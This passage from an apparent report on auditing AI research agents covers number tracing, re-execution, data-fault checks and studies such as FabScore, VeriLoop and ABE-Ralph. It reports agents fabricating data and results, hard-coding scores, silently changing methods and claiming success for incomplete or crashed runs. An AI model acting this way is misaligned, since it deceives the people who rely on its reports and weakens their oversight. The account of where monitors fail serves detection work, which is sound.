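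The gap between recall and the false-positive rate grew from 19 to 37 percentage points. Recall also fell, though possibly by chance. Anyone who has part of a program audited should therefore tell the auditor exactly which part it is, because an auditor that expects a complete solution will correctly report that the part is incomplete.

Neither recall figure measures how often the auditor identified the actual error. Dong read 20 of the flags on correct steps. Some pointed to real differences between the code and its description, and others to contradictions in SciCode's instructions or to tests too weak to tell correct output from incorrect output.

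### Bugs that the specification never settled

Some apparent misses occur because the task description is incomplete. Suppose a function must return the position of the largest number in a list. For the list 3, 8, 8, both the second and the third position satisfy the description. If a hidden test accepts only the second, a program that returns the third counts as defective, but an auditor that sees only the description and the code has no reason to flag it.

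Dong studied short, general-purpose programs. Of 110 programs that failed hidden tests, the first three groups of auditors missed 57 in every reading. Two models judged that in 44 of those 57, the description did not determine the result the test expected. This evidence is fairly weak because no person checked the ratings, one of the two models had designed the study, and an earlier classification had explained most of the same cases differently. Additional auditors also flagged some of the ambiguous cases, so ambiguity does not make a failure impossible to flag.

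To test whether ambiguous descriptions caused most of the misses, Dong added a missing rule to the description of 32 such programs. The auditor then identified the failing behaviour in 9 of them. It identified none with the original descriptions, and none when irrelevant text of the same length was added instead. However, a model had guessed the added rules from the failing inputs, and most of its guesses contradicted the hidden tests. All nine successes came from cases where the guess did not contradict the tests, and they involved only five different problems. The result suggests that a clearer description can help, but there are too few successes to show that ambiguity caused most of the misses.

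SciCode has the same weakness. The expert audit *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found 263 defects in the 65 test problems, 192 of which cause the tests to reject correct solutions. In the largest group, with 77 defects, the reference answer depends on a particular convention that the instructions don't specify.

One problem is to write a matrix as the product of two others, Q and R. Reversing the signs of the last column of Q and the last diagonal entry of R leaves the product unchanged, much as 6 equals both 2 × 3 and −2 × −3, but the test accepts only one choice of signs. Another problem's instructions exclude values exactly on a boundary, while its reference solution includes them. A third requires agreement to within one part in 10<sup>15</sup>, which is finer than ordinary computer arithmetic can reliably deliver.

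Hu and colleagues corrected the problems and tested 12 models on both versions. The models' scores on individual steps rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, because the tests had caused many of the apparent failures.

This makes Dong's recall figures for scientific code uncertain. Dong included a step only if at least one of Claude Haiku's three attempts passed, which removed tests that no solution could satisfy. This filter kept tests that required an arbitrary convention if one attempt happened to follow it. Some of the 22 steps that were counted as defective but that the auditor passed in the second version may therefore have been correct. Some faulty code may also have been counted as correct, because Hu and colleagues found eight tests that were too lenient.

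*RTLReviewBench* (2026) found a similar case when it tested 12 models as reviewers of code for computer chips. Eleven of them missed no more than 3.5% of the bugs in its main test, though they often rejected correct designs. There was only one design on which all 12 failed, and its specification conflicted with the reference solution.

### Faults in the data

Correct code can still produce a wrong result from faulty data. For the data study, Dong drew 280 samples of 120 rows each from four public tables on concrete, aircraft noise, power plants and superconductors. Each sample came with a card explaining the columns and their units. Half the samples were clean, and each of the others had one of seven planted faults, with 20 samples per fault.

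Dong compared the auditor, which read each sample four times, with a deterministic check written from the cards. The check tested for impossible values, duplicated rows, codes for missing data and columns with unexpected whole numbers. It flagged 92 of the 140 faulty samples and none of the clean ones. The auditor flagged 65 faulty samples and 4 clean ones. Together they flagged 112 faulty samples, including 20 that only the auditor flagged.

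Most of those additional catches were samples in which part of a column was in the wrong unit or two columns were swapped. The check missed 28 such samples, and the auditor correctly identified the fault in 18 of them. In one, the table gave a mean radius of 1.6 picometres for three atoms whose radii differed by up to 135 picometres. The auditor noticed that this was impossible. The largest radius must be at least 135 picometres, so the mean of the three must be at least 45. The planted fault had converted the mean to ångströms, a unit 100 times as large, without changing the label.

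The auditor flagged none of the 20 samples with duplicated rows, while the deterministic check caught all of them. Both missed all 20 samples with a shuffled target, in which Dong had exchanged the values to be predicted among 30% of the rows, for example by giving one concrete mixture the measured strength of another. The check missed these because every value was still plausible for its column and only its connection to the rest of the row was wrong.

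## How can reported numbers be checked against the raw logs?

Some errors arise only when the agent writes up its results. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran an auditor over the traces of 300 research runs. Of the 3,964 violations it flagged, 57.6% concerned misreported results or inflated contributions. A program can catch many such errors by looking up each reported number in the files that the experiment wrote, a method called number tracing.

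### Tracing a number step by step

Suppose the report on the bird project contains the sentence "The third run reached 91.5% accuracy" and cites run3.log. That log ends with the line `test_accuracy = 0.9148`. A tracing program checks the claim in five steps.

1. It extracts 91.5 from the sentence, along with the percent sign, the single decimal place and the name of the log.
2. It normalises the number. A percentage in a report may be a fraction in a log, and the long minus sign of a typeset report is a different character from the hyphen in a log, so the program has to treat these forms as equivalent.
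3. It opens run3.log and finds 0.9148, which is 91.48%.
4. It compares the two values at the precision of the report. With one decimal place, they may differ by at most 0.05. The difference here is 0.02.
5. It decides that the numbers match. If they didn't, it would state what kind of mismatch it had found.

The table shows this result beside two invented cases that fail.

| Sentence in the report | Entry in the logs | Verdict |
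|---|---|---|
| "The third run reached 91.5% accuracy." | `test_accuracy = 0.9148` | Match |
| "Adding traffic noise raised accuracy by 1.24 percentage points." | `accuracy_change = -0.0124` | Sign mismatch |
| "The three runs averaged 91.3%." | 0.9100, 0.9140 and 0.9148, in three separate logs | No match |

The sign mismatch is a serious error because it reverses the conclusion, even though the digits match. The average is correct, but the agent calculated it while writing the report and never saved it, so the program cannot find 91.3 and raises a false alarm.

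Every step of checking numbers against logs involves choices that affect the result. In *ScientistOne*, the writing agent tags each sentence that contains a number with a line of the experiment log, and a program compares the two. Of 639 numbers, 627 passed. At most four of the 12 failures were real mismatches, and most of the others came from faulty extraction. For example, the program took the "80" in "80GB GPU" for an experimental result and read a mathematical subscript as −1. It also accepted differences of up to 5%, a generous tolerance that would let a reported accuracy of 91.3% pass against a logged 87.0%.

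Tracing programs usually skip numbers such as 3 or 10, which appear in almost any log, because a match would prove nothing. As a result, they miss false statements about whole numbers, such as the claim of five runs in the bird project. Such errors are common enough to matter. In one collection of AI-written papers, a model acting as judge found a paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Catching these errors requires a separate rule that counts the runs or rounds.

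### Real numbers in the wrong place

If the report names no source for a number, a program can only search all the files. A large project contains so many numbers that most values turn up somewhere, and a match therefore proves little. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem by hand-labelling 256 numbers from 18 submissions by AI research agents. Excluding settings and extraction errors left 211 reported results. The files supported 158 of them. Another 47 appeared only as a different quantity, and six did not appear as a result at all.

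In one of the 47 cases, the agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. In another, it gave a multiplier of 1.57, and the only match was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. The search accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in another. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues made reported values wrong by shifting them slightly, the search still matched 88% of the altered values to something in the files.

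Reporting a score from the wrong experiment can change a result by a large amount. In one mismatch from the *ScientistOne* audit, the final program scored 22.79 on its task, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 25.39, which came from a different experiment.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues check whether a reported number belongs to the quantity the paper describes by comparing the words around it with the labels around each matching value in the files. One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The files contain 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`, so both the words and the value match. Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result of a new method. That value appears 24 times in the files, but the entry whose labels best match the paper's wording is a configuration setting.

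The program also guards against coincidence by repeating the search for up to ten nearby values that the paper does not contain. It certifies the reported number only if that number fits its surroundings better than all of these decoys. Of the 85 numbers the program certified, human labels supported 78. However, it certified only about a third of the numbers that had support. In a held-out test sample, people found support for 19 of the 31 numbers the program did not certify. A failed trace is therefore not evidence that the number is false, but it is a reason to look further.

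The language model Claude Opus 5.5, given the same passages and candidate entries as the human labellers, erred in the opposite direction from the program. It recognised 95% of the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 that belonged to something else. On the data not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both the model and the program accepted were supported.

Agents can make reported numbers easier to check by citing a source for each one, as CrossAudit requires. An auditor then has to compare the sentence with one label instead of 24, though the citation can still point to the wrong line.

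### Reports that disagree with their files

Dong tested which faults CrossAudit's citation check can catch. He or she built a small project around each of 74 correct solutions to SciCode problems, then made a faulty version of each project. A project contained the program, its inputs, a script that runs the program and writes a log, a results file that cites lines of the log, and a one-paragraph report that cites a source for each number.

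In 49 of the twins, the files contradicted each other. Dong had multiplied a value by 1,000, reversed its sign, replaced it with one from another test case, changed it by 5% or swapped two of its digits. In the other 25 twins, Dong fabricated a value that was 1,000 times too large or wrong by 5%, and wrote it into the log, the results file and the report.

| | Inconsistent reports flagged (of 49) | Consistent fabrications flagged (of 25) | Clean projects flagged (of 74) |
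|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Model auditor, four readings | 49, after seeing the check's findings | 23 | 12 |

The check caught every inconsistent report, so a model could hardly have done better on them. The model also scored 49 out of 49, but its instructions included the check's findings, so that score is little evidence of its ability.

The check found no mismatch in the fabrications because all three files contained the same wrong number. The model caught most of them by working out the answer from the code and the inputs. One report gave 1,000 for a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The model calculated it for the two small distributions in the input file and got 1. Dong found sound reasoning of this kind behind 21 of the 23 flags. In the other two cases, the model miscalculated and happened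 to flag a project that was faulty anyway.

This result probably depends on the size of the projects. Each output was a single number or a list of at most ten, often simple enough to calculate by hand. A model cannot work out a trained neural network's accuracy by reading the training script, so it would have no answer of its own to compare with a false 91.3%. Dong recommends using the model as a secondary check for small projects, not as a substitute for running the code.

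Dong also read the model's 12 flags on clean projects and judged eight correct. Seven of those projects had a report stating that the program ran on the inputs in a particular file, when the test supplied them directly. Two projects, including one of those seven, had an output with a label that contradicted the documented unit. The other four flags were false alarms, based on wrong calculations or a nonexistent syntax error.

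### Faults too small for re-execution

Dong also tested re-execution. It caught the fabrications that the citation check could not, but it missed four faults among the 74 twins. In all four, the correct output was close to zero.

Dong compared each output with the reported value using a standard function from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, it treats a new value *a* and a reference value *b* as equal if

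|*a* − *b*| ≤ 0.00000001 + 0.00001 × |*b*|

The second term on the right allows for a small relative error, and the first allows for rounding when the values are close to zero. Suppose the program returns 0.000000000002 and the report gives 0.000000002, which is 1,000 times as large. The difference is about 0.000000002, below the fixed allowance of 0.00000001, so the function accepts the reported value.

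Removing the fixed allowance would not solve the problem. Two of the four outputs were zeros that ordinary computer arithmetic had turned into tiny non-zero numbers. These can change from one machine to the next, so a purely relative comparison would keep flagging them. The allowance has to suit the quantity, because an error of 0.000000002 is irrelevant in an accuracy score but would be enormous in an atomic distance measured in metres.

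### Why agreement is not proof

A match between files shows only that the agent copied a number correctly. The log comes from the agent's own work, so an error in the program puts the wrong number in the log, and the results file and the report then repeat it. The bird project's 91.3% would pass any tracing program once the agent saved the average, even though the test set was full of near-copies of training recordings.

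An agent can also invent the evidence. SciIntegrity-Bench (Yang et al.) describes a run in which Claude 4.6 Sonnet received a file of sensor readings that had nine column headings and no data. The agent reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It gave an average vibration and a bearing temperature, named four machines that were not in the file, and issued a maintenance schedule for them. The figures were consistent with one another, and the agent had written every file except the original data file, so an auditor would have to open that file to discover the problem.

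VeriLoop can record a fingerprint of each log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This reveals later tampering, but it does not show whether the agent invented the log in the first place. Stronger evidence has to come from outside the agent's control, such as a log that the computing system writes and the agent cannot edit.

Tracing is still worthwhile because most fabricated results contradict existing logs. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, puts the share at 85.9%, as cited in the VeriLoop paper by Yang and colleagues.

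### VeriLoop's fixed checks

VeriLoop combines number tracing with checks on the code, and then passes the project to a model auditor. Its tracing program applies four rules:

- A number must have the same sign in the report as in the log.
- If a line of the report names a log, the numbers on that line must occur in that log.
- An average and its margin of error must occur together on one line of a log, as must the two ends of an interval.
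- Any number with at least three digits after the decimal point must have a match in some log, allowing for rounding and changes of unit.

The code checks analyse the structure of each script without running it. They look for six patterns, including scores typed into a print statement, random data that the program generates when the real data are missing, and versions chosen by their accuracy on the test set. Another pattern is a ranking that counts only the alternatives with strictly higher scores, which puts the program's own answer first even if every alternative ties with it.

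Yang and colleagues tested all this on the 16 frozen projects that include the denominator bug. The table lists a project as blocked by a model if that model blocked it in at least two of three readings.

| Auditor | Defective projects blocked (of 7) | Clean projects blocked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 7 | 0 |
| Codex | 7 | 0 |
| Fixed checks or Codex | 7 | 2 |

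Codex was the most reliable, giving the right verdict in every reading. Haiku raised two false alarms in individual readings, which the majority vote removed. Giving the two Claude models the agent's own summary of its work changed none of their majority verdicts.

The fixed checks missed the denominator bug and a report that drew too strong a conclusion from correct numbers. They blocked five projects but identified the actual fault in only four. The fifth was a sales report that gave a total of 720.591 when the monthly figures added up to 720.587. The checks blocked it mainly because the report showed amounts in millions and the program failed to match 28 of them. When Yang and colleagues corrected the total, the checks blocked the report again.

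Both false alarms came from number tracing. One report described a result as "1.4598 percentage points below" another, and the log contained −1.4598. The word "below" does the work of the minus sign, but the program saw a positive number in one place and a negative one in the other. In the other project, the agent gave an interval of 0.9965 to 0.9985 for an accuracy of 0.9975. No log contained these limits. The report explained that they came from a standard approximation, applied to the 25 errors in 10,000 test cases that the log did record. The calculation is easy to repeat:

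1.96 × √(0.9975 × 0.0025 / 10,000) ≈ 0.00098

Adding this margin to 0.9975 and subtracting it gives the reported limits.

The project with the interval is also the one that Yang and colleagues relabelled. They originally classed it as defective, and its folder name still contains "Fabricated CI" (confidence interval). After an internal review, they reclassified it as clean under a new rule that accepts a correct calculation from logged numbers if the report discloses it. The rule is sensible, but they adopted it after seeing the results, and it affects the comparison. Under the original label, Codex catches seven of eight defective projects instead of seven of seven. The fixed checks do better than in the table, catching six of eight with one false alarm among eight clean projects.

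Even without that complication, the test is too small to support precise claims. Catching seven flaws out of seven is compatible with a true recall of about 65%. The same team built and labelled the projects. It also finished writing the fixed checks while it could see these 16 projects, so the checks may fit them better than they would fit new work.

### Unseen projects and published papers

Yang and colleagues locked the code for the fixed checks and tested it on 21 further scenarios from SciIntegrity-Bench. Claude Haiku completed 18 of them and avoided the trap in every one. That left no flaws for the checks to find, so the test measured false alarms but not recall. Nobody yet knows what share of flaws they would find in projects the checks' developers had not seen.

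The code checks raised no false alarms in the 18 projects. The tracing program examined 289 numbers and wrongly flagged two. One was 0.425, the midpoint between 0.75 and 0.10. The log contained both endpoints, but the script had calculated the midpoint without printing it. The other was 3.542, which the report quoted from the input data folder, where the program did not search. Six of the reports contained no numbers with three decimal places, so the program had nothing to trace in them.

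Yang and colleagues also traced the numbers in seven showcase papers published by the developers of AI-Researcher, an autonomous research system. Of 184 numbers, 32 had no match in the published files. Seven of these were harmless details, such as settings and descriptions of the data, and the other 25 were results in the tables of three papers.

| Subject of the paper | Unsupported values | What the published logs contain |
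|---|---|---|
| Recommending items to users | 20 | The paper gives a recall of up to 0.1226 among the top 40 recommendations. The highest value in 12 logs is 0.0693. |
| Compressing images into codes | 3 | The paper gives the same error, 0.0077, for three model sizes. The value appears in none of the logs. |
| Generating images | 2 | The paper gives two final training errors. All five logs are empty. |

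A reader cannot confirm the numbers, and in the paper on recommendations the published logs point to a much weaker result than the one in the table. These findings don't prove that the agent made the numbers up, since it may have run experiments whose logs the developers did not publish.

### Checking only that the evidence exists

A simpler check is whether any evidence exists at all. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, describes a system that relies on MLflow, a program for recording experiments. Before an experiment starts, EviBound rejects any plan that contains placeholders such as "TBD" or does not name a run, the files it should produce and the measures of success. Afterwards, it looks up the run in MLflow and checks that its status is "finished" and that the required files are there. If the plan sets a range for a measure, EviBound also checks that the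 recorded value lies within it.

Chen tested the system on eight tasks that Chen had designed, with one run each. The rate of false claims was 100% with no checks, 25% with only the check after the run, and 0% with both checks. These figures overstate the benefit of the checks. Without them, the agent did not have to record its work in MLflow, but Chen still counted a completed task with no record as a false claim. The 25% comes from two tasks whose claims the check after the run had correctly rejected and kept out of the report. The full system verified seven tasks and blocked one at the planning stage.

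Chen argues that one run per task is enough because a record either exists or does not. Looking up the same record twice would give the same result, but an agent may create the record in one run and fail to create it in the next, so the rates could well change if the tasks were run again.

EviBound would miss most of the errors at this stage of an agent's work because it does not compare the report with the files. In Chen's example plan, the validation loss may be anywhere between 0 and 5. If the log contains 4.8 and the report gives 1.2, the run still passes because the logged value is in range. A check of file names would also accept the five empty logs from AI-Researcher, since the files exist. VeriLoop's evidence rules are stricter and reject a log that is empty or cut off early.

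### Which flags should stop a result

A fixed check should block a result only if a flag almost always means a real fault. Yang and colleagues would let the code checks block and pass the findings about numbers to the model auditor as hints. CrossAudit lets every failed check block, which is reasonable under its stricter conditions, because the agent has to cite a passage for each number and therefore knows in advance what the check will compare. The evidence supports a division along these lines:

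| Flag | Who should deal with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The run or its log is missing, empty or unfinished | Block | There is nothing to support the result. |
| A number differs from the passage it cites | Block | The check caught all 49 such reports in Dong's study and flagged no clean project. |
| The code prints a typed-in score or replaces missing data with random numbers | Block, provisionally | VeriLoop's code checks raised no false alarms, but on few projects. |
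| The sign differs between a sentence and a log | Model | Words such as "below" can replace a minus sign. |
| A number has no match in any log | Model, then a person if the model finds no source | Many such numbers are correct calculations or come from the input data. |
| A number exists but may describe something else | Model and a person | Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of 47 misplaced numbers. |

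The pattern that flags choosing versions by their test accuracy needs more caution than the other code checks because it relies on variable names, which can mislead. In the bird project, for example, the validation set was called test_loader. A model or a person should confirm what the variable holds before the flag stops any work.

Blocking every number without a match in the logs would soon become impractical. Two false alarms in 289 numbers is a rate of 0.7%. If each number independently has that chance of being wrongly flagged, a sound paper with 100 such numbers has about an even chance of at least one false alarm. The agent can remove many of these flags itself by putting the calculation into a script that prints the result to a log. If a project requires this from the start, blocking untraced numbers becomes practical, because legitimate averages and midpoints will also appear in the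 logs.

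## What does an auditor gain by running the code?

Number tracing relies on the research agent's own logs, while an auditor that runs the code produces its own evidence. It can rerun an experiment unchanged and check whether it gets the reported number. If the agent invented the log, or changed the program after saving the results, the new output will probably differ.

An auditor can also change the code to test a suspicion. In the bird project, repairing the split lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 84.6%.

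An auditor sometimes needs a measurement that no log contains. The bird project's logs give one accuracy for all 2,000 test files. An auditor could run one of the trained programs on those files again and score those with a twin in the training set separately from those without. Suppose the program gets 1,499 of the 1,611 files with a twin right (93.0%), but only 329 of the other 389 (84.6%). Together these give the 91.4% in the second log. The auditor has found a gap that points to the leak without training anything.

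### Training on shuffled labels

Running the code can also reveal a leak that the auditor has not located. In one well-known check, the auditor shuffles the labels, so that each recording has a random species name, and runs the whole project again. The songs are now unrelated to the labels, so a correct program will score close to chance on the test set. A score well above chance means that information about the test labels has leaked into training.

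Suppose the bird project covers 20 equally common species, so that guessing is right 5% of the time. The probe has four steps.

1. The auditor copies the project and deletes the old results.
2. It shuffles the species names among the 10,000 original recordings, before the script makes the noisy copies.
3. It runs the agent's script unchanged.
4. It compares the accuracy on the test set with 5%.

In the faulty project, every noisy copy has the same false label as its original. The program can memorise that a certain recording is a "wren" and give the same answer for its twin in the test set, which is also labelled "wren". If it memorised every training file and recognised every twin, it would get 1,611 files right, plus about 19 of the other 389 by luck, for an accuracy of 81.5%. A real program would memorise less, but even an accuracy of 20% would be far above chance. Once the agent has repaired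 the split and tests on 1,000 recordings without twins, luck alone will usually give an accuracy between 3.6% and 6.4%.

The auditor has to shuffle the labels before the copying step. Shuffling the labels of all 20,000 files afterwards would give most twins different labels, so memorising one would not help with the other, and the faulty project would also score at chance.

A result at chance does not prove that the project is sound. The scaling mistake described earlier uses the test measurements but not the test labels, so the probe would miss it. It would also miss a program that reads the species from the file name, because the name no longer predicts the label after shuffling. Choosing the best version by its test accuracy would raise the score only slightly above 5%, which is hard to tell from luck.

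### FabScore's audit of 144 papers

FabScore, the system by Chen and colleagues, gives a coding agent a paper and its code. The agent works in four stages that combine reading with running the code.

1. **Extraction.** The agent lists every numerical result in the tables and the results section, and every figure, as a separate claim.
2. **Static analysis.** It reads the paper, code and logs, and settles the claims that it can without running anything.
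3. **Execution.** It runs the relevant experiments for the claims that remain.
4. **Verdict.** It assigns each claim to one of six categories.

Chen and colleagues applied this to 144 AI-generated papers, and the agent extracted 6,978 claims from them. Ninety of the papers came from three automated research systems, including FARS. The other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author.

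| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, the logs or a new run support the claim. | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data in the paper. | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the one in the paper. | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The reported value differs from what the code produced. | 3.0% |
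| No code files | The agent finds no code for the claim. | 28.8%, together with the next row |
| Insufficient evidence | The agent finds relevant material, but too little to decide. | See above |

The code, data or results contradicted 21.2% of the claims. A claim with several faults gets the label of the earliest one, so a false number from an experiment on the wrong data counts as data fabrication.

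The most common cause of the 1,174 experiment fabrications, at 44.6%, was a simulated or typed-in value used in place of part of an experiment. One paper reported that a method succeeded in 85.5% of attempts, but the evaluation script had produced that figure by adding random noise to a typed-in success rate of 0.85. Another 24.0% came from wrong formulas or measures, and 18.8% from steps that did not follow the paper's description. When the data were at fault, the agent had usually substituted synthetic data for the real data in the paper. A language model sorted the cases by cause, so these shares are approximate.

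The rate ranged from 0.4% of claims in the FARS papers to 53.6% in the worst group. FabScore found a contradiction in only 3 of its 30 FARS papers, whereas volunteers had recorded an integrity violation in 27.9% of the papers they reviewed. The volunteers also looked for problems that FabScore does not check, such as invented citations and faulty experimental design.

A low rate can also mean there was little to check. In the accepted conference papers, FabScore could not settle 68.5% of the claims. Even so, 59.3% of those papers contained at least one contradiction, as did 81.5% of the rejected papers in the sample.

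The conference's own AI reviewers raised concerns about only 13.8% of the false claims that FabScore found in the submissions. They had mostly judged the text. Of the 49 reviews that caught a false claim, 63.3% pointed to a contradiction within the paper and only 4.1% to a mismatch with the code.

This advantage over the reviewers came largely from reading the code and logs. Stored logs or result files already contradicted 85.9% of the 206 result fabrications. In one FARS paper, for example, the agent reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but its results file contained 2.2. New runs exposed 21 of the result fabrications (10.2%), which make up 1.4% of all the contradictions. Running the code can also confirm a claim, but this count leaves out that benefit.

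### What the more precise auditor missed

Chen and colleagues tested FabScore with two coding agents on the same 30 papers. Six people with experience in AI research checked the flags, two to each flag.

| Coding agent | Flags | Confirmed by people | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 144 | 142 | 98.6% |
| Codex, with GPT-5.4 | 337 | 270 | 80.1% |

The full study used Claude Code because it raised so few false alarms. But Codex found 270 confirmed cases in the same papers. If both agents counted claims the same way, the papers contained at least 270 fabrications, and Claude Code found at most 142 of them, or about 53%. Its true recall could be much lower, since nobody searched for cases that both agents had missed. The 21.2% rate for all the papers comes from Claude Code, so it is probably too low.

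The comparison is uncertain because one agent may have split a false table into more claims than the other, but the difference is still large enough to matter when choosing an auditor. People found too little evidence to decide 54 of Codex's 67 unconfirmed flags, so these claims were often worth another look. A journal that wants to accuse an author of fabrication might prefer Claude Code, while a research group checking its own work before publication might prefer Codex.

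### A correct number from the wrong method

An agent's code can reproduce a reported number while using a different method from the one the report describes. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their auditor, ReAgent, compares the report with the code, then runs the experiments. They applied it to 96 projects from AutoSOTA, a system whose agents try to improve on the results of published AI papers. People established the correct verdicts, and Claude models suggested possible problems for them to check.

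Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 of the 96 projects. In eight of those, the code contradicted the report's description of the method or the experiment. An auditor that only reran the code would have approved all eight, but ReAgent's reading stage caught seven of them.

Across all 96 projects, the reading stage flagged 23 of the 28 with such a contradiction, but also 16 of the 68 without one. The running stage correctly judged whether the numbers could be reproduced in 87 projects. Both stages were right in 68 projects (70.8%). Codex, using the same model and materials but not ReAgent's procedure, got both judgments right in 34.

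### Anchoring an audit in a published method

An auditor can judge a method more reliably when it has a reference that states what the method must contain. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes ABE-Ralph, a system built around this idea. The system directs an agent reproducing a published experiment and audits the outcome.

Before the agent writes any code, ABE-Ralph needs a contract derived from the original paper. The contract lists the paper's claims, data sets, comparison methods, essential components and expected results. In one contract, a method for finding text passages that answer a question should return a relevant passage among the first 20 results for 78% of questions, though anything from 73% to 80% is acceptable. The method must also beat an older one that matches words.

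The contract limits how the agent may respond to problems. If the computer runs out of memory, for example, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink the images from 256 to 64 pixels across.

Yu and colleagues ran ABE-Ralph on 30 well-known machine-learning methods. They found at least one problem in 17 of the 30 runs and sorted the problems into five types.

| Problem | Runs (of 30) | Example |
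|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves out or replaces an essential part of the test. | 5 | It never ran the older image generator that the new one was supposed to beat on speed. |
| It changes the procedure without saying so. | 6 | It trained a summarising program from scratch instead of starting from the trained version. |
| It works at a scale that reverses the conclusion. | 4 | An image-recognition method that depends on large amounts of data lost to an older one on a small data set. |
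| It saves correct numbers under unexpected names. | 2 | It wrote "acc" instead of "accuracy". |
| It stops early but presents the test as complete. | 16 | It finished 4 of 12 planned conditions. |

Unexpected names cause trouble for the program that reads the results, but they do not make an experiment wrong. The other problems can mislead a reader. In one run, the agent's code crashed in all nine attempts at continuous control, such as making a simulated robot walk. The agent still reported success at continuous control, based on a much simpler task with only two possible actions.

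ABE-Ralph checks a finished run in three ways. According to its formulas, a numerical check tests whether the new method still outperforms the older one and whether its result is close to the published value. A language model then judges whether the evidence supports the paper's claims. A structural check compares the organisation of the code with that of the reference method.

The published algorithms check less than these formulas specify, which leaves most of the checking to the language model. The numerical check confirms only that the results file has an entry for each data set and for the method, without comparing any values. The structural check searches the main program for the required components, so an agent might pass by defining a component that the program never uses.

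Yu and colleagues report that 93% of the runs executed successfully. ABE-Ralph scored 58.8 out of 100 on a combined measure of design, reliability, rigour and completeness, while Claude Code scored 51.0 with equivalent instructions. In a separate comparison, the average score of 44.2 fell by 5.5 points when the language model's review was removed, but by only 0.7 when the numerical check was removed.

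These scores measure how well the system reproduced the experiments, not how many shortcuts it detected. Yu and colleagues did not compare its findings with independent human labels, so ABE-Ralph's recall and false-positive rate are unknown, and the 13 runs without a recorded problem may contain problems that the checks missed. The five types are still useful as a list of things to look for.

### How well agents reproduce published code

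An auditor first has to get someone else's program to run, which can mean finding old software versions and correcting file paths. Agents have improved rapidly at this. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce particular results from published studies, given their code and data. In 2024, the best agent solved about a fifth of the tasks at the hardest level, where agents get no instructions beyond the project's general description. The maintainers of the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard have since declared the benchmark solved.

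In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether the high scores were genuine. They found errors in 15 tasks and possible shortcuts in 20, corrected or removed them, and added new tasks. On the resulting 39 tasks, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 100%. On 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, two agents got everything right.

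The software around the model makes a large difference. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the 39 tasks in Codex and 51.3% in a simpler agent. Agents also succeeded more often when they repaired the original code (95.2% of 269 cases) than when they rewrote it (67.8% of 59). An auditor that rewrites the code also ends up testing its own work instead of the research agent's. ReAgent may correct file paths and software settings but may not change the method.

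Performance on social science is more uneven. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex completed 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right in 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so in 35.8%. Codex often failed because a software package was missing or the code contained a file path from the original researcher's computer.

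People can save time by handing this work to an agent. In an experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. The work took about 2.1 times as long without an agent. The agent completed the reproduction without help in 19 of the 25 sessions that used one.

Both benchmarks consist mainly of code that is known to work. Alizadeh and colleagues, for instance, kept only results that were identical in three manual runs, except for ten tasks that lacked the necessary data. The scores show that agents can run sound research code. But a research agent's project may be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and an auditor has to tell these cases apart.

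### When two runs disagree

A program that trains a model usually starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same code can give different results. Fixing the random seed helps, but calculations on graphics cards can still vary slightly. An auditor therefore has to decide how large a difference from the reported result counts as a contradiction.

The three logged runs of the bird project ended at 91.00%, 91.40% and 91.48%. Their average is 91.3% and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.26 points. If results follow the usual bell curve, a further run should fall within this range 95% of the time:

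average ± *t* × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of runs and *t* is a factor from a standard table that allows for the uncertainty of a small sample. For three runs, *t* is 4.30, and the range is 91.3 ± 1.3, or about 90.0% to 92.6%. A rerun at 90.4% would be within that range. The 84.6% after the repair is far outside it, so the leak clearly mattered. With ten runs and the same spread, the range would shrink to ± 0.6 points.

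The same variation limits what the auditor can say about the repaired project. Noise now appears to raise accuracy from 84.1% to 84.6%, but with only one run of each version, a gap this small could easily be chance. The auditor would have to run both versions several times before concluding that noise helps.

The tolerance is best set before the rerun, because otherwise an auditor can widen it until the result fits. *ReproBridge* (2026), a study of ways to make research code easier to reproduce, counts a new result as a success only if it falls within an interval fixed in advance. The interval also has to suit the quantity being measured, as CrossAudit's four misses near zero showed.

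Research systems often fail to publish what an auditor needs to repeat a run exactly. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% of systems release their code, but only 38% release seeds and traces. For many experiments, an auditor without the seeds and traces can still run the code with several new seeds and compare the averages, so the survey goes too far when it concludes that independent re-execution is impossible without them. However, the auditor cannot check whether the agent's particular run took place as reported.

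### Missing files and smaller reruns

Many projects cannot be rerun. Shen and colleagues excluded 92 of 188 AutoSOTA projects because three had no report, ten had no code, and 79 lacked a data set or a trained model. They classed the excluded projects as unverifiable instead of inconsistent, because a missing file is not evidence that a result is false.

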